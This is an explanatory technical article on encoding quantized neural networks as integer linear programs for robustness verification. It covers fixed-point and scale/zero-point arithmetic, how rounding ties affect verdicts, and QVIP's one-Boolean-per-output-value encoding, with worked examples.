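# Integer linear programming encodings for verifying quantized neural networks

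## What a quantized network computes and what verifying it means

A feed-forward neural network maps one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, to another, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function. The function is most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. Small devices often lack the memory and energy to run a network at that precision, so engineers quantize it by replacing its weights, inputs and layer outputs with integers of a few bits, commonly eight. The resulting quantized neural network (QNN) needs only integer arithmetic. Tesla designed its Full Self-Driving chip primarily for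 8-bit QNNs (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *QVIP*).

A small, well-chosen change to an image can make a network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Testing can find such inputs but cannot show that none are left. Formal verification aims either to prove that a property holds for every input in some region or to find a concrete input that breaks it. Zhang and colleagues translate this question for a quantized neural network (QNN) into linear equations and inequalities over integers, which they pass to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver. They describe this as the first such translation for QNNs. Earlier tools for multi-bit networks expressed the question as logical formulas over fixed-width machine integers and passed these to SMT solvers.

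### Numbers and layers

Zhang and colleagues describe a number format by three items, ⟨τ, Q, F⟩. The sign marker τ tells whether the format is signed or unsigned, Q is the total number of bits, and F is the number of those bits that hold the fractional part. A signed format covers the integers from −2^(Q−1) to 2^(Q−1) − 1, an unsigned one those from 0 to 2^Q − 1. To store a real number u, one multiplies it by 2^F, rounds to the nearest integer, and clips: a result outside the range moves to the nearest end of it. With the signed format of 4 bits, 2 of them fractional, the number 1.2345 becomes 4 × 1.2345 = 4.938, which rounds to 5, and 5 stands for 5/4 = 1.25. (Many deployed networks use a more general scheme, with an arbitrary real scale and an integer offset called the zero point.)

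A layer with integer inputs x̂, integer weights Ŵ and integer biases b̂ then computes its j-th output as follows:

```
ŷ_j = clip( round( 2^(F_out − F_in − F_w) · Σ_k Ŵ_jk x̂_k  +  2^(F_out − F_b) · b̂_j ),  lb,  ub )
```

Here F_in, F_w, F_b and F_out are the fractional bits of the inputs, weights, biases and outputs, and lb and ub are the lower and upper clipping limits. The powers of two only convert between fixed-point formats. An input x̂ represents x̂/2^F_in and a weight Ŵ represents Ŵ/2^F_w, so their product has F_in + F_w fractional bits, and the first factor rescales the sum to the F_out fractional bits of the output format. In later layers the inputs are already in the output format, so the factor becomes 2^(−F_w). If the hardware allocates enough bits for the sum, as *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) explicitly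 assumes, the sum is exact and only rounding and clipping introduce error.

The formula contains no separate ReLU because lb is 0 in hidden layers, so clipping turns every negative result into 0. Clipping at 0 after rounding gives the same value as applying ReLU before rounding, since rounding never moves a number across zero. The upper limit, which an ordinary ReLU lacks, makes the function constant for large inputs as well. In the output layer, the scores need no ReLU, so lb is the lower end of the output format and may be negative.

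### A network small enough to compute by hand

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Inputs and layer outputs are unsigned 6-bit integers with 4 fractional bits, so they run from 0 to 63 and stand for multiples of 1/16. The weights are signed 6-bit integers, also with 4 fractional bits, and all biases are zero. The exponent in the layer formula is therefore 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 in the first computing layer and −4 again in the second, which means division by 16 in both. Leaving off the hats:

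```
y₁ = clip( round( (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16 ),  0, 63 )      z₁ = clip( round( (12y₁ + 5y₂)/16 ), 0, 63 )
y₂ = clip( round( (24x₁ + 17x₂)/16 ), 0, 63 )      z₂ = clip( round( (13y₁ + 7y₂)/16 ), 0, 63 )
```

Multiplying the real-valued input (0.616, 0.114) by 16 gives (9.856, 1.824), which rounds to x = (10, 2). For the first hidden neuron, 9 · 10 − 20 · 2 = 50, and 50/16 = 3.125 rounds to 3. For the second, 24 · 10 + 17 · 2 = 274, and 274/16 = 17.125 rounds to 17. The output layer takes these hidden values (3, 17) and computes 12 · 3 + 5 · 17 = 121 for the first class and 13 · 3 + 7 · 17 = 158 for the second. Since 121/16 = 7.5625 and 158/16 = 9.875, the rounded scores are z₁ = 8 and z₂ = 10, so the network predicts the second class. Dividing the scores by 16 gives 0.5 and 0.625, close to the 0.499 and 0.640 of the original floating-point network.

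Where Zhang and colleagues write out the constraints for the whole network, they give the weight from y₂ to z₁ as 10 instead of 5. This must be a slip, because a weight of 10 would give 206/16 = 12.875, so z₁ would be 13 and the predicted class would be 1, whereas the paper gives the output as (8, 10) and the class as 2. The real-valued score of 0.499 also fits a weight near 5/16 and is far too low for one near 10/16.

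### Local robustness and ties

Verifiers most often check local robustness. Given a reference input and an integer radius r, the network is robust if every input within distance r receives the same class as the reference input. An input in that region that receives a different class is an adversarial example, or counterexample. The usual distance is the largest change in any single coordinate (the L∞ norm), so for a network with two input coordinates the region is a square of grid points, cut off at the limits of the range from 0 to 63. The maximum robustness radius is the largest r at which the network is still robust.

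"The same class" needs a rule for equal scores, and low-bit scores are often equal. Zhang and colleagues choose the first index with the highest value. Around (10, 2) with r = 1 there are nine inputs, and the network gives them these scores (z₁, z₂):

| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 9 | (8, 10) | (7, 9) | (6, 8) |
| x₁ = 10 | (8, 10) | (8, 10) | (7, 10) |
| x₁ = 11 | (9, 12) | (9, 12) | (8, 10) |

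The second score is higher in every cell, so the table proves that the network is robust at radius 1. Such a table would be far too large to compute for a realistic network. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so a radius of 1 already allows up to 3^784 variants, a number with 375 digits.

The predicted class changes at (2, 2). The first hidden neuron receives a negative sum and outputs 0, and the second computes 82/16 = 5.125, which rounds to 5. The output layer computes 25/16 = 1.5625 and 35/16 = 2.1875, which both round to 2. Ties go to the first index, so the class is 1. Since (2, 2) is at distance 8 from (10, 2), the maximum robustness radius of (10, 2) is at most 7.

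Class 1 can win only through a tie, because the second score before rounding exceeds the first by (y₁ + 2y₂)/16, which is never negative, and rounding preserves order. The tie rule therefore decides whether the network has any adversarial examples. In their experiments, Giacobbe and colleagues require only that no other score exceed that of the original class, and by that condition the input (10, 2) would be robust at every radius. Both conventions are acceptable, but a proof of robustness under one does not establish it under the other.

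The input (2, 2) also shows why a robustness proof for the real-valued network may not hold for the quantized one. Without rounding, class 2 wins at every input except (0, 0), so a verifier that works with real numbers would correctly prove robustness at radius 8 around (10, 2), but the QNN has a counterexample in that region. Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often the two networks differ in robustness on 244 MNIST images. At 6 bits, 25.0% of the images were robust in the real-valued network but vulnerable in the quantized one, and 3.3% were the reverse. At 10 bits, each figure was 0.4%.

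### Integer programs and how a solver searches them

A linear program is a set of linear equations and inequalities over real-valued variables, often with a linear objective to maximize or minimize. An integer linear program (ILP) also requires every variable to be an integer, while a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) requires this of only some variables. Verification requires only determining whether the constraints have a solution, so it needs no objective. The constraints describe the input region, reproduce the network's layers, and require the output to violate the property. Any solution contains a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds throughout the region.

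Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but integer programming is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that verifying a QNN of fixed precision against linear constraints is also NP-complete, as it is for real-valued networks, so in this sense an ILP is no harder than the problem it encodes. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, had earlier proved that verifying QNNs is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and probably harder than NP. But their theorem concerns properties written in a logic of bit operations, and their construction writes bit-widths as binary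 numbers, so a short description can specify neurons with enormous bit-widths. For fixed precision, Alsmann and colleagues find that verification is NP-complete even with such properties.

A solver starts on an integer program by solving its LP relaxation, which keeps the same constraints but lets the integer variables take fractional values. Every integer solution also satisfies the relaxation, so if the relaxation has no solution, neither does the integer program. If the relaxation's solution gives an integer variable a fractional value, the solver splits the problem into two subproblems that exclude that value, then relaxes and solves each in turn. This method is called branch and bound. The rule that matters most for verification, given in Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*, is that a branch whose relaxation is infeasible contains no integer solution and needs no further search.

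Suppose that a and b must each be 0 or 1 and that 2a + 2b = 3. The relaxation has a solution, a = 1 and b = 0.5, so the solver branches on b. If b = 0, then a must be 1.5, which is out of range. If b = 1, then a must be 0.5, and branching on a gives 2 = 3 or 4 = 3, both impossible. No branch contains a solution, so none exists. The solver proves a network robust in the same way, but with thousands of variables.

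The search is short when the relaxation is tight, meaning it admits little beyond the integer solutions. Quantization loosens the relaxation. A real-valued ReLU has two straight pieces, but each neuron of the small network above has 64 flat steps, and each additional bit doubles that number. Henzinger and colleagues concluded that this makes techniques based on linear programming "extremely inefficient" for QNNs. Later ILP encodings differ mainly in how they express these steps.

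### Sound and complete

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, a 2024 paper on a related problem, defines a verifier as sound if it produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. Users can therefore trust a sound verifier when it answers "proved". A complete verifier never answers "don't know", but it may take a very long time to finish.

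The words "sound" and "complete" have slightly different meanings when applied to an encoding. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines an encoding as sound if it misses no behaviour of the network and complete if it adds none. If an encoding misses a behaviour, the constraints can be infeasible even though a counterexample exists, and the solver then reports a false proof. If it adds behaviours, proofs remain valid, but the solver can return counterexamples that the actual network classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that their encoding is both sound and complete.

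An exact encoding settles a property only if the solver's search finishes. Branch and bound over integers with finite ranges has finitely many cases, and fixing all the integer variables leaves a linear program with a definite answer. Bounding methods that need less computation don't guarantee this. *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that a verifier that branches on ReLU neurons and uses a sound bounding method can be incomplete even if it examines every case. Solvers also calculate in floating point with small tolerances, so the guarantee is weaker in practice than on paper. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) lists three verifiers for ordinary networks that use MILP to refine bounds from faster methods, and describes them as "claimed to be sound and complete".

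An encoding is exact only for a particular definition of the arithmetic. "Round to nearest", for example, does not specify how to round a value halfway between two integers. The small network produces such a value at the input (3, 0), where y₂ is 72/16 = 4.5 before rounding.

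## Fixing the arithmetic the encoding must reproduce

At the input (3, 0), y₂ is 4.5 before rounding, and an encoding must specify whether that becomes 4 or 5. It must also specify how scale factors are stored, how wide the sum is and where the zero point is added. A proof applies to the arithmetic in the constraints, so it holds for a device only if the device computes the same integers. Zhang and colleagues chose the simplest arithmetic, in which every scale is a power of two. PyTorch and TensorFlow allow arbitrary scales and zero points. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, modelled that more general scheme for their verifier, EQV.

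### Scales, zero points and the four steps

EQV's scheme stores a real number γ as the integer q = round(γ/s + z) and reads it back as s(q − z). The scale s, a positive real number, is the size of one integer step, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0. The quantizer then clips q to the range of the integer type. For example, s = 4/255 ≈ 0.0157 and z = 64 cover the real numbers from −1 to 3 with the integers 0 to 255. With these values, −1 becomes 0, 3 becomes 255, and 0 becomes exactly 64.

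Let the weights, inputs and outputs of a layer have scales s_w, s_x and s_y and zero points z_w, z_x and z_y. Replacing each real number in a weighted sum by its scale times (integer − zero point) gives

```
s_y (y − z_y) = Σ_i s_w (W_i − z_w) · s_x (x_i − z_x)
```

Dividing by s_y leaves a sum of integer products and a single real factor, s_w s_x / s_y. Huang and colleagues write the j-th output of a layer with a ReLU as four steps:

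```
(i)    a   = z_y + (s_wj · s_x / s_y) · Σ_i (W_ij − z_wj)(x_i − z_x) + b_j
(ii)   r   = round(a)
(iii)  c   = clip(r, lb, ub)
(iv)   y_j = max(c, z_y)
```

Each neuron j has its own weight scale s_wj and zero point z_wj, while all neurons in a layer share s_x and s_y. For 8-bit unsigned outputs, lb and ub are 0 and 255. Step (iv) is the ReLU, which compares with z_y because z_y represents real zero. The quantizer fixes all scales and zero points before the network runs, so only the inputs vary in step (i), and the expression is linear in them.

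The power-of-two scheme is the special case with s = 2^(−F) and z = 0. In the small network, every scale and the factor are 1/16. A scale not restricted to powers of two makes better use of the available integers. The first hidden neuron has the real weights 0.5625 and −1.25, which the 6-bit format stores as 9 and −20, although its integers go down to −32. With a scale of 1.25/31 ≈ 0.0403 for this neuron alone, the weights become 14 and −31. At the input (10, 2) the sum is 14 · 10 − 31 · 2 = 78, and 78 × 0.0403 = 3.145 rounds to 3, as before. However, hardware cannot apply the resulting factor with a bit shift alone.

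### Fusing layers

Many networks apply batch normalization between the weighted sum v and the ReLU. During training, it standardizes each neuron's values over a batch of examples. After training, the mean μ, variance σ², learned multiplier γ and learned offset β are fixed, and batch normalization computes γ(v − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is a linear function plus a constant, as is the weighted sum, so quantization tools merge the two. If g = γ/√(σ² + ε), the original weights W become gW and the bias b becomes g(b − μ) + β. With W = 0.5, b = 0.2, g = 4, μ = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the merged weight is 2 and the merged bias is 0.7. An input of 1 gives 2.7 with or without merging.

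When batch normalization is merged into a layer, the quantizer rounds gW instead of W, and the device rounds once per merged layer. The verifier must encode this merged arithmetic, because treating batch normalization as a separate quantized layer would add a rounding that the device never performs. The factor g also differs between neurons, so merging can leave one neuron with weights many times larger than another's, which is a good reason to give each neuron its own weight scale.

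Huang and colleagues merge the ReLU into the clip, as the power-of-two formula does, but their lower limit is the larger of lb and z_y instead of 0. If z_y is 10 and the range is 0 to 255, the merged step clips to the range 10 to 255. The merge leaves the solver one fewer maximum operation per neuron and doesn't change any output.

### From the formula to the kernel

A kernel, the compiled routine that computes a layer on a particular processor, may only approximate the four steps because the real factor has to fit the processor's number format. *ShiftQAT* (2026), a paper on training networks for small accelerators, describes the integer-only method that Jacob and colleagues published in 2018. Before deployment, a tool splits the real factor into a fixed-point number and a power-of-two shift. The device then multiplies the sum by an integer and shifts the result right.

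*ZTA-Q* (2026) describes an open-source chip design that reproduces the arithmetic of TensorFlow Lite, TensorFlow's version for small devices. The chip collects the sum in a 32-bit accumulator and multiplies it by a 16-bit integer, the multiplier scaled by 2^15. It then shifts the result right by 15 bits and rounds, shifts again by an amount specific to the output channel, and rounds again.

For the factor 1.25/31, such a kernel can use 0.64516 × 2^(−4) and store 0.64516 as 21,141/2^15. It scales a sum of 78 to 50.32, rounds that to 50, and divides by 16 to get 3.125, which rounds to 3. The input (19, 5) has the sum 14 · 19 − 31 · 5 = 111. The four-step formula gives 111 × 1.25/31 ≈ 4.476, which rounds to 4. The kernel's first stage rounds 71.61 to 72, which creates a tie in the second stage because 72/16 is exactly 4.5. If the second stage rounds ties up, the kernel outputs 5.

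Rounding the stored multiplier matters less. *DQT* (2025), which trains networks in integer arithmetic, shows that rounding such constants adds a small, bounded error to every operation, and that this error grows with the integers the constants multiply. A 16-bit multiplier between 0.5 and 1 has a relative error of at most one part in 2^15, which changes an output near 255 by less than 0.008. The first rounding stage in the example can change the output by up to 0.5/16, or about 0.031. *ZTA-Q* reports that a design must keep both rounding stages, particularly the one after the shift, to stop small deviations from accumulating across the network. An integer program can reproduce both stages exactly, but needs a second rounded variable for each neuron.

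The bias needs a similar check. In Jacob and colleagues' method, the bias is a 32-bit integer at the accumulator's scale, and the kernel adds it before applying the factor. EQV's step (i) adds b_j after applying the factor. The two agree only if b_j equals the factor times the stored bias, which is rarely a whole number. With a factor of 0.0403, a stored bias of 30 contributes about 1.21 output steps. Rounding this to 1 in the encoding would lower the neuron's pre-rounding value by 0.21 for every input.

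Overflow is easier to rule out. With 8-bit numbers and any zero points, each product in the sum is at most 255 × 255 = 65,025 in size, so a signed 32-bit accumulator can hold 33,025 of them. A neuron with 784 inputs is far below that limit unless its bias is very large. Some x86 kernels add pairs of products in 16 bits for speed, and these sums can saturate because 2 × 255 × 127 = 64,770 exceeds the signed 16-bit maximum of 32,767. If saturation is possible, the encoding must model it, or the quantizer must restrict the weights to prevent it.

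According to *ShiftQAT*, a fixed-function accelerator can rescale only by a power-of-two shift that the user sets for each layer. For such a device, Zhang and colleagues' power-of-two formula is closer to the deployed arithmetic than EQV's real scales, provided that the rounding matches.

### Values halfway between two integers

Zhang and colleagues first define rounding only as "round-to-nearest", but their constraints assign the output t to values from t − 0.5 up to, but not including, t + 0.5. This is rounding half up, so 4.5 becomes 5. EQV's two rounding inequalities also round half up, since for 4.5 they allow 5 and exclude 4. Alsmann and colleagues likewise round up when the discarded fraction is 0.5 or more.

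Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, use nearly the same power-of-two layer formula as Zhang and colleagues but round ties to the nearest even integer, so 4.5 becomes 4 and 5.5 becomes 6. Floating-point hardware also rounds this way by default, so a kernel that uses the processor's conversion to integers normally does too. The second rounding stage in *ZTA-Q* depends on the number's sign and the discarded bits, so it can detect exact ties and treat positive and negative ties differently.

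Ties are common under power-of-two scaling. If the sums are spread evenly over all remainders, dividing by 16 produces a tie once in 16 sums. The output layer of Zhang and colleagues' 6-bit test networks divides by 32 and has ten neurons, so under the same assumption about one input in four would produce a tie in at least one score. Scaling by a real factor such as 0.0403 almost never produces an exact half in the formula, but the two-stage kernel reintroduces ties because its second stage divides an integer by a power of two.

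With rounding half to even, the result the encoding must reproduce can also depend on whether the zero point is added before or after rounding. EQV adds it before, whereas Debbas and colleagues add it after in their general definition of quantization. With a zero point of 1, the value 2.5 becomes round(3.5) = 4 if the zero point is added before rounding and round(2.5) + 1 = 3 if it is added after. Rounding half up gives the same result either way, since adding an integer shifts the result by that integer.

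### How the rule changes a verdict

In the small network, the choice of rule changes the maximum robustness radius of (10, 2). At radius 7 the region contains the 150 inputs with x₁ from 3 to 17 and x₂ from 0 to 9. Class 1 needs a tie, and the two scores can round to the same integer only if they differ by at most 1 beforehand, that is, if (y₁ + 2y₂)/16 ≤ 1. Only seven of the 150 inputs meet this condition:

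| Input | y₁ and y₂ before rounding | Scores, half up | Scores, half to even |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1.6875 and 4.5 | (3, 4) | (3, 3) |
| (3, 1) | 0.4375 and 5.5625 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| (3, 2) | −0.8125 and 6.625 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| (3, 3) | −2.0625 and 7.6875 | (3, 4) | (2, 4) |
| (4, 0) | 2.25 and 6 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| (4, 1) | 1 and 7.0625 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| (4, 2) | −0.25 and 8.125 | (3, 4) | (2, 4) |

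With rounding half up, class 2 wins at all seven, so the network is robust at radius 7. Since (2, 2) is a counterexample at radius 8, the maximum robust radius is 7.

When ties round half to even, y₂ at (3, 0) is 4 instead of 5. The scores before rounding are 44/16 = 2.75 and 54/16 = 3.375, and both round to 3. The tie goes to class 1, so (3, 0) is a counterexample. It is at distance 7 from (10, 2), and no closer input changes class, so the maximum radius is 6. A verifier that rounds half up would prove robustness at radius 7, even though a device that rounds half to even would misclassify (3, 0).

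These radii hold for the output weights 12 and 5 in z₁. Zhang and colleagues print 12 and 10. The 10 may be a misprint for 5, but they may instead have lost a minus sign before the 12, since −12 and 10 also give the published scores at (10, 2). With −12 and 10, the input (9, 3) scores (10, 8), so the network is not robust even at radius 1. The version with 12 and 5 is therefore best regarded as an adaptation of their example.

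### Does EQV capture PyTorch's rounding?

Huang and colleagues describe EQV as the first formal verification tool that "precisely captures" the quantization scheme of popular frameworks. Relative to earlier tools, the claim is well founded for scales, zero points and fused layers. It is not established for rounding ties, because the paper's main text neither states PyTorch's tie rule nor compares EQV's arithmetic with the output of a PyTorch kernel.

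PyTorch's general rounding function, `torch.round`, rounds ties to the even integer, whereas EQV's constraints round them up. The constraints may still be correct for PyTorch's quantized layers, because each layer's kernel is separate code and PyTorch uses different kernels on different processors, but half up is not a safe assumption. The same mismatch could occur within EQV, which, besides solving the integer program, searches for counterexamples by following gradients through a floating-point copy of the network that includes a rounding operation. If that operation is `torch.round`, the search and the integer program round some ties differently.

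### Testing the arithmetic against the kernel

A user can check a counterexample by running it on the device, but a proof of robustness provides no input to run, so the user has to check the encoding's arithmetic before the proof. The simplest way is to write that arithmetic as an ordinary program, run it and the real kernel on the same inputs, and compare the integer outputs.

The comparison should cover every layer, not just the predicted class. The two rounding rules give different classes for one of the 150 inputs at radius 7, but different hidden values for 11. A random sample of 100 inputs from the region would miss the change of class about half the time, but would miss all 11 hidden-layer differences only about once in 2,000 samples.

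The steps after the sum (multiplier, shift, rounding, zero point and clipping) depend on the inputs only through the sum, so they can be tested exhaustively. For a neuron with 784 inputs and 8-bit numbers, the sum without its bias lies between −50,979,600 and 50,979,600, which gives about 102 million cases to test for each pair of multiplier and shift. If the kernel stores its bias as a 32-bit integer, each sum S can be tested with a layer whose weights all represent zero and whose bias is S, because the kernel then rescales exactly S. Sampled inputs are then needed only to test the computation of the sum, including any 16-bit intermediate steps.

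Sampling also catches errors in reading the model file. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) describes moving 8-bit weights from PyTorch into ESBMC, a software model checker. PyTorch stores a weight matrix with one row per output, but the encoding used one row per input, so the matrices had to be transposed. If a matrix is square, skipping the transpose causes no size error, and the solver verifies a different network.

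The test should run the same kernel as the target device, because a laptop test does not establish how a different kernel on a microcontroller behaves. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) notes that existing schemes largely verify models on computers and servers, and that near a decision boundary a small numerical shift can change the predicted class and void the guarantee.

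## Encoding rounding and clipping with one Boolean variable per output value

A neuron's weighted sum is linear in its inputs, so it can go into an integer linear program unchanged, but rounding and clipping are nonlinear and have to be encoded. The output of a 6-bit neuron is a staircase function of the value s before rounding. It is 0 until s reaches 0.5, 1 from there until 1.5, and so on up to 63, where it stays however large s becomes. QVIP, a tool built by Zhang and colleagues, uses one Boolean variable, which can only be 0 or 1, for each output value.

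### Four constraints for any staircase

A staircase, or piecewise constant function, divides its domain into k consecutive intervals and has a single value on each. Let the borders be a₀ < a₁ < … < a_k, and let f(s) = t_i whenever a_(i−1) ≤ s < a_i. With Booleans v₁ to v_k, the constraints for y = f(s) are:

```
choice:   v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k = 1
output:   y = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + t_k v_k
upper:    s < a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k
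lower:    s ≥ a₀v₁ + a₁v₂ + … + a_(k−1) v_k
```

Some assignment of the Booleans satisfies these constraints exactly when y = f(s). If the constraints hold, the choice constraint makes one Boolean v_i equal to 1 and the rest 0. The upper and lower constraints then reduce to a_(i−1) ≤ s < a_i, so s lies on step i, and the output constraint reduces to y = t_i, which is f(s). Conversely, if y = f(s), then s lies on exactly one step i, and setting v_i to 1 and the other Booleans to 0 satisfies all four constraints.

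The bottom and top steps of a clipped neuron extend to minus and plus infinity, which cannot be used as coefficients. Zhang and colleagues replace a₀ with −M and a_k with M, where M is a very large number. The proof still works as long as s stays between −M and M.

### The first hidden neuron written out

In the small network, y₁ can take 64 values, so its staircase has 64 steps and 63 borders between them, from 0.5 to 62.5. Numbering the Booleans by output value, so that v_t = 1 means y₁ = t, gives these constraints:

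```
v₀ + v₁ + … + v₆₃ = 1
y₁ = 0·v₀ + 1·v₁ + 2·v₂ + … + 63·v₆₃
(9x₁ − 20x₂)/16  <   0.5·v₀ + 1.5·v₁ + … + 62.5·v₆₂ + M·v₆₃
(9x₁ − 20x₂)/16  ≥  −M·v₀ + 0.5·v₁ + 1.5·v₂ + … + 62.5·v₆₃
```

(Gurobi does not accept strict inequalities, so QVIP replaces the "<" by "≤" with a small margin.)

At the input (10, 2), the left-hand side is 3.125. This satisfies the constraints for v₃ = 1, which require a value of at least 2.5 and less than 3.5. Setting v₂ = 1 would require a value below 2.5, setting v₄ = 1 would require at least 3.5, and the other choices fail in the same way, so y₁ must be 3. At the input (2, 2), the left-hand side is −1.375, and only v₀ = 1 satisfies the constraints, because the bottom step covers everything from −M up to 0.5.

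M must exceed every value the sum can reach. For y₂, the largest sum is (24 · 63 + 17 · 63)/16 = 161.4375. If M were 100, the input (60, 20), where the sum is 111.25, would satisfy the constraints for none of the 64 output values. The model would exclude this input, and a solver could then report a proof that does not cover it.

### How the layers chain

In the general form, s is a real-valued variable. Zhang and colleagues remove it by writing the weighted sum in its place, as the constraints for y₁ already do. The constraints stay linear, and the remaining variables are all integers. The constraints for the first output neuron, with Booleans w₀ to w₆₃, use y₁ and y₂ just as those for y₁ used the inputs:

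```
w₀ + w₁ + … + w₆₃ = 1
z₁ = 0·w₀ + 1·w₁ + … + 63·w₆₃
(12y₁ + 5y₂)/16  <   0.5·w₀ + 1.5·w₁ + … + 62.5·w₆₂ + M·w₆₃
(12y₁ + 5y₂)/16  ≥  −M·w₀ + 0.5·w₁ + … + 62.5·w₆₃
```

The layers connect through these shared variables. Once the inputs have values, the constraints of the first hidden layer allow only the outputs that the network would compute, those outputs determine the next layer, and so on to the last. For the input (10, 2), each neuron has exactly one Boolean equal to 1:

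| Neuron | Sum before rounding | Boolean equal to 1 | Interval it requires | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 3.125 | the one for 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3 |
| y₂ | 17.125 | the one for 17 | 16.5 to 17.5 | 17 |
| z₁ | 7.5625 | the one for 8 | 7.5 to 8.5 | 8 |
| z₂ | 9.875 | the one for 10 | 9.5 to 10.5 | 10 |

With both inputs between 0 and 63, the constraints for the whole network have exactly 64 × 64 = 4,096 solutions, one for each pair of input values. The encoding therefore represents the network's behaviour exactly on these inputs.

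A solver can also use these constraints to search for inputs whose scores satisfy a given condition, whereas running the network computes scores from given inputs. For example, if we add the constraints z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 2, the input (2, 2) is among the solutions.

### Size

Each neuron outside the input layer needs four constraints at any bit-width. It also needs one Boolean for each value it can output, which for an unsigned Q-bit format means 2^Q Booleans, or 64 at 6 bits and 256 at 8 bits. A hidden neuron with a signed output format needs half as many because its lower limit is 0, so it never outputs negative values.

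The running example has four such neurons, so it needs 16 constraints and 256 Booleans. Its four outputs and two inputs bring the total to 262 variables. For the three network shapes on which Zhang and colleagues tested QVIP, the full encoding has these sizes:

| Neurons per layer | Constraints | Booleans, 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 64, 10 | 296 | 1,184 | 4,736 | 18,944 | 75,776 |
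| 784, 64, 32, 10 | 424 | 1,696 | 6,784 | 27,136 | 108,544 |
| 784, 100, 10 | 440 | 1,760 | 7,040 | 28,160 | 112,640 |

The paper reports network sizes of 858 to 894 neurons, but 784 of these are input pixels, which need no encoding of rounding or clipping. The other 74 to 110 neurons do the computation.

The solver also does more work when constraints have many terms. A neuron in the first hidden layer of these networks has up to 784 weights, and each appears in both the upper and the lower inequality, which makes up to 1,568 terms. The Booleans add fewer terms than that at 6 bits (255) and 8 bits (1,023), but more at 10 bits (4,095).

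These figures are upper limits, because QVIP first uses interval analysis to drop steps that no input in the region can reach. For y₁ at radius 4 around (10, 2), 9 of the 64 Booleans remain. The size of the full encoding also does not predict the solving time, since most of the 10-bit networks took less time to verify than their 6-bit counterparts.

The Booleans also affect how a solver can branch. Setting v₇ to 1 fixes the neuron's output at 7, but setting it to 0 rules out only one of 64 values, so that subproblem is almost as hard as the original. The output y₁ is also an integer variable, and branching on it gives a more even split, for example into y₁ ≤ 7 and y₁ ≥ 8.

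### The 1-bit encoding it generalizes

Zhang and colleagues call their encoding a "non-trivial generalization" of an encoding for binarized neural networks, whose weights and layer outputs are only −1 or 1. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) starts from a mixed-integer program with real-valued variables for each neuron's weighted sum and the result of batch normalization. The neuron outputs 1 if the normalized value is at least 0, and −1 otherwise.

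They then removed the real-valued variables by substitution, a step that QVIP repeats for more bits. In one of their examples, a neuron computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, and batch normalization adds 0.1, multiplies by 0.12/2 and adds another 0.1. The result is at least 0 exactly when x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27 (rounded), which is the same as x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1 because x₁ − x₂ is an integer. One integer threshold thus replaces five real parameters, and the neuron outputs −1 only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.

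A binarized neuron is a staircase with two steps. The choice constraint becomes v₁ + v₂ = 1, so v₂ is always 1 − v₁ and one Boolean is enough. That Boolean can also stand for the output, which leaves only the upper and lower inequalities. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, prove such a formulation correct for binarized networks with integer biases, with one binary variable and two inequalities per neuron. Instead of a generic M, they use the smallest and largest values that the neuron's weighted sum can take. Writing the two inputs and the output of the neuron above as 0 or 1 instead of −1 or 1, and calling them u₁, u₂ and v, their inequalities become

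```
2v − 2  ≤  2(u₁ − u₂)  ≤  4v − 2
```

At u₁ = u₂ = 0, these constraints give 0.5 ≤ v ≤ 1. The only integer in that range is 1, the correct output, but the LP relaxation also allows 0.5. In a network with many such neurons, these fractional outputs feed into the next layer and the slack accumulates. Kim and Luedtke report that the natural formulation is often hard to solve for this reason, even though it uses the fewest Booleans possible.

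Narodytska and colleagues used the integer program mainly as a step towards a Boolean formula for a SAT solver, which decides whether such formulas have solutions. On 200 MNIST robustness problems in which each pixel could change by at most 1, the SAT encoding solved 180 and the integer program 130. For multi-bit networks, Zhang and colleagues went back to the integer program. It handles a staircase with 64 steps better than a SAT formula does, because the weights are no longer just −1 and 1, and a linear constraint can use arbitrary integer coefficients directly.

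### What QVIP covers

QVIP handles feed-forward ReLU networks with the power-of-two fixed-point scaling set out earlier, but not the arbitrary scales and zero points that Huang and colleagues model. Each layer may have its own number format. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026), which reformulates verification for specialized optimization hardware, also describes QVIP as an exact method for fixed-point networks. Zhang and colleagues intend it for small devices, where networks have few neurons and few bits, and accept that large networks may require approximate, incomplete methods. They leave other architectures and activation functions to future work.

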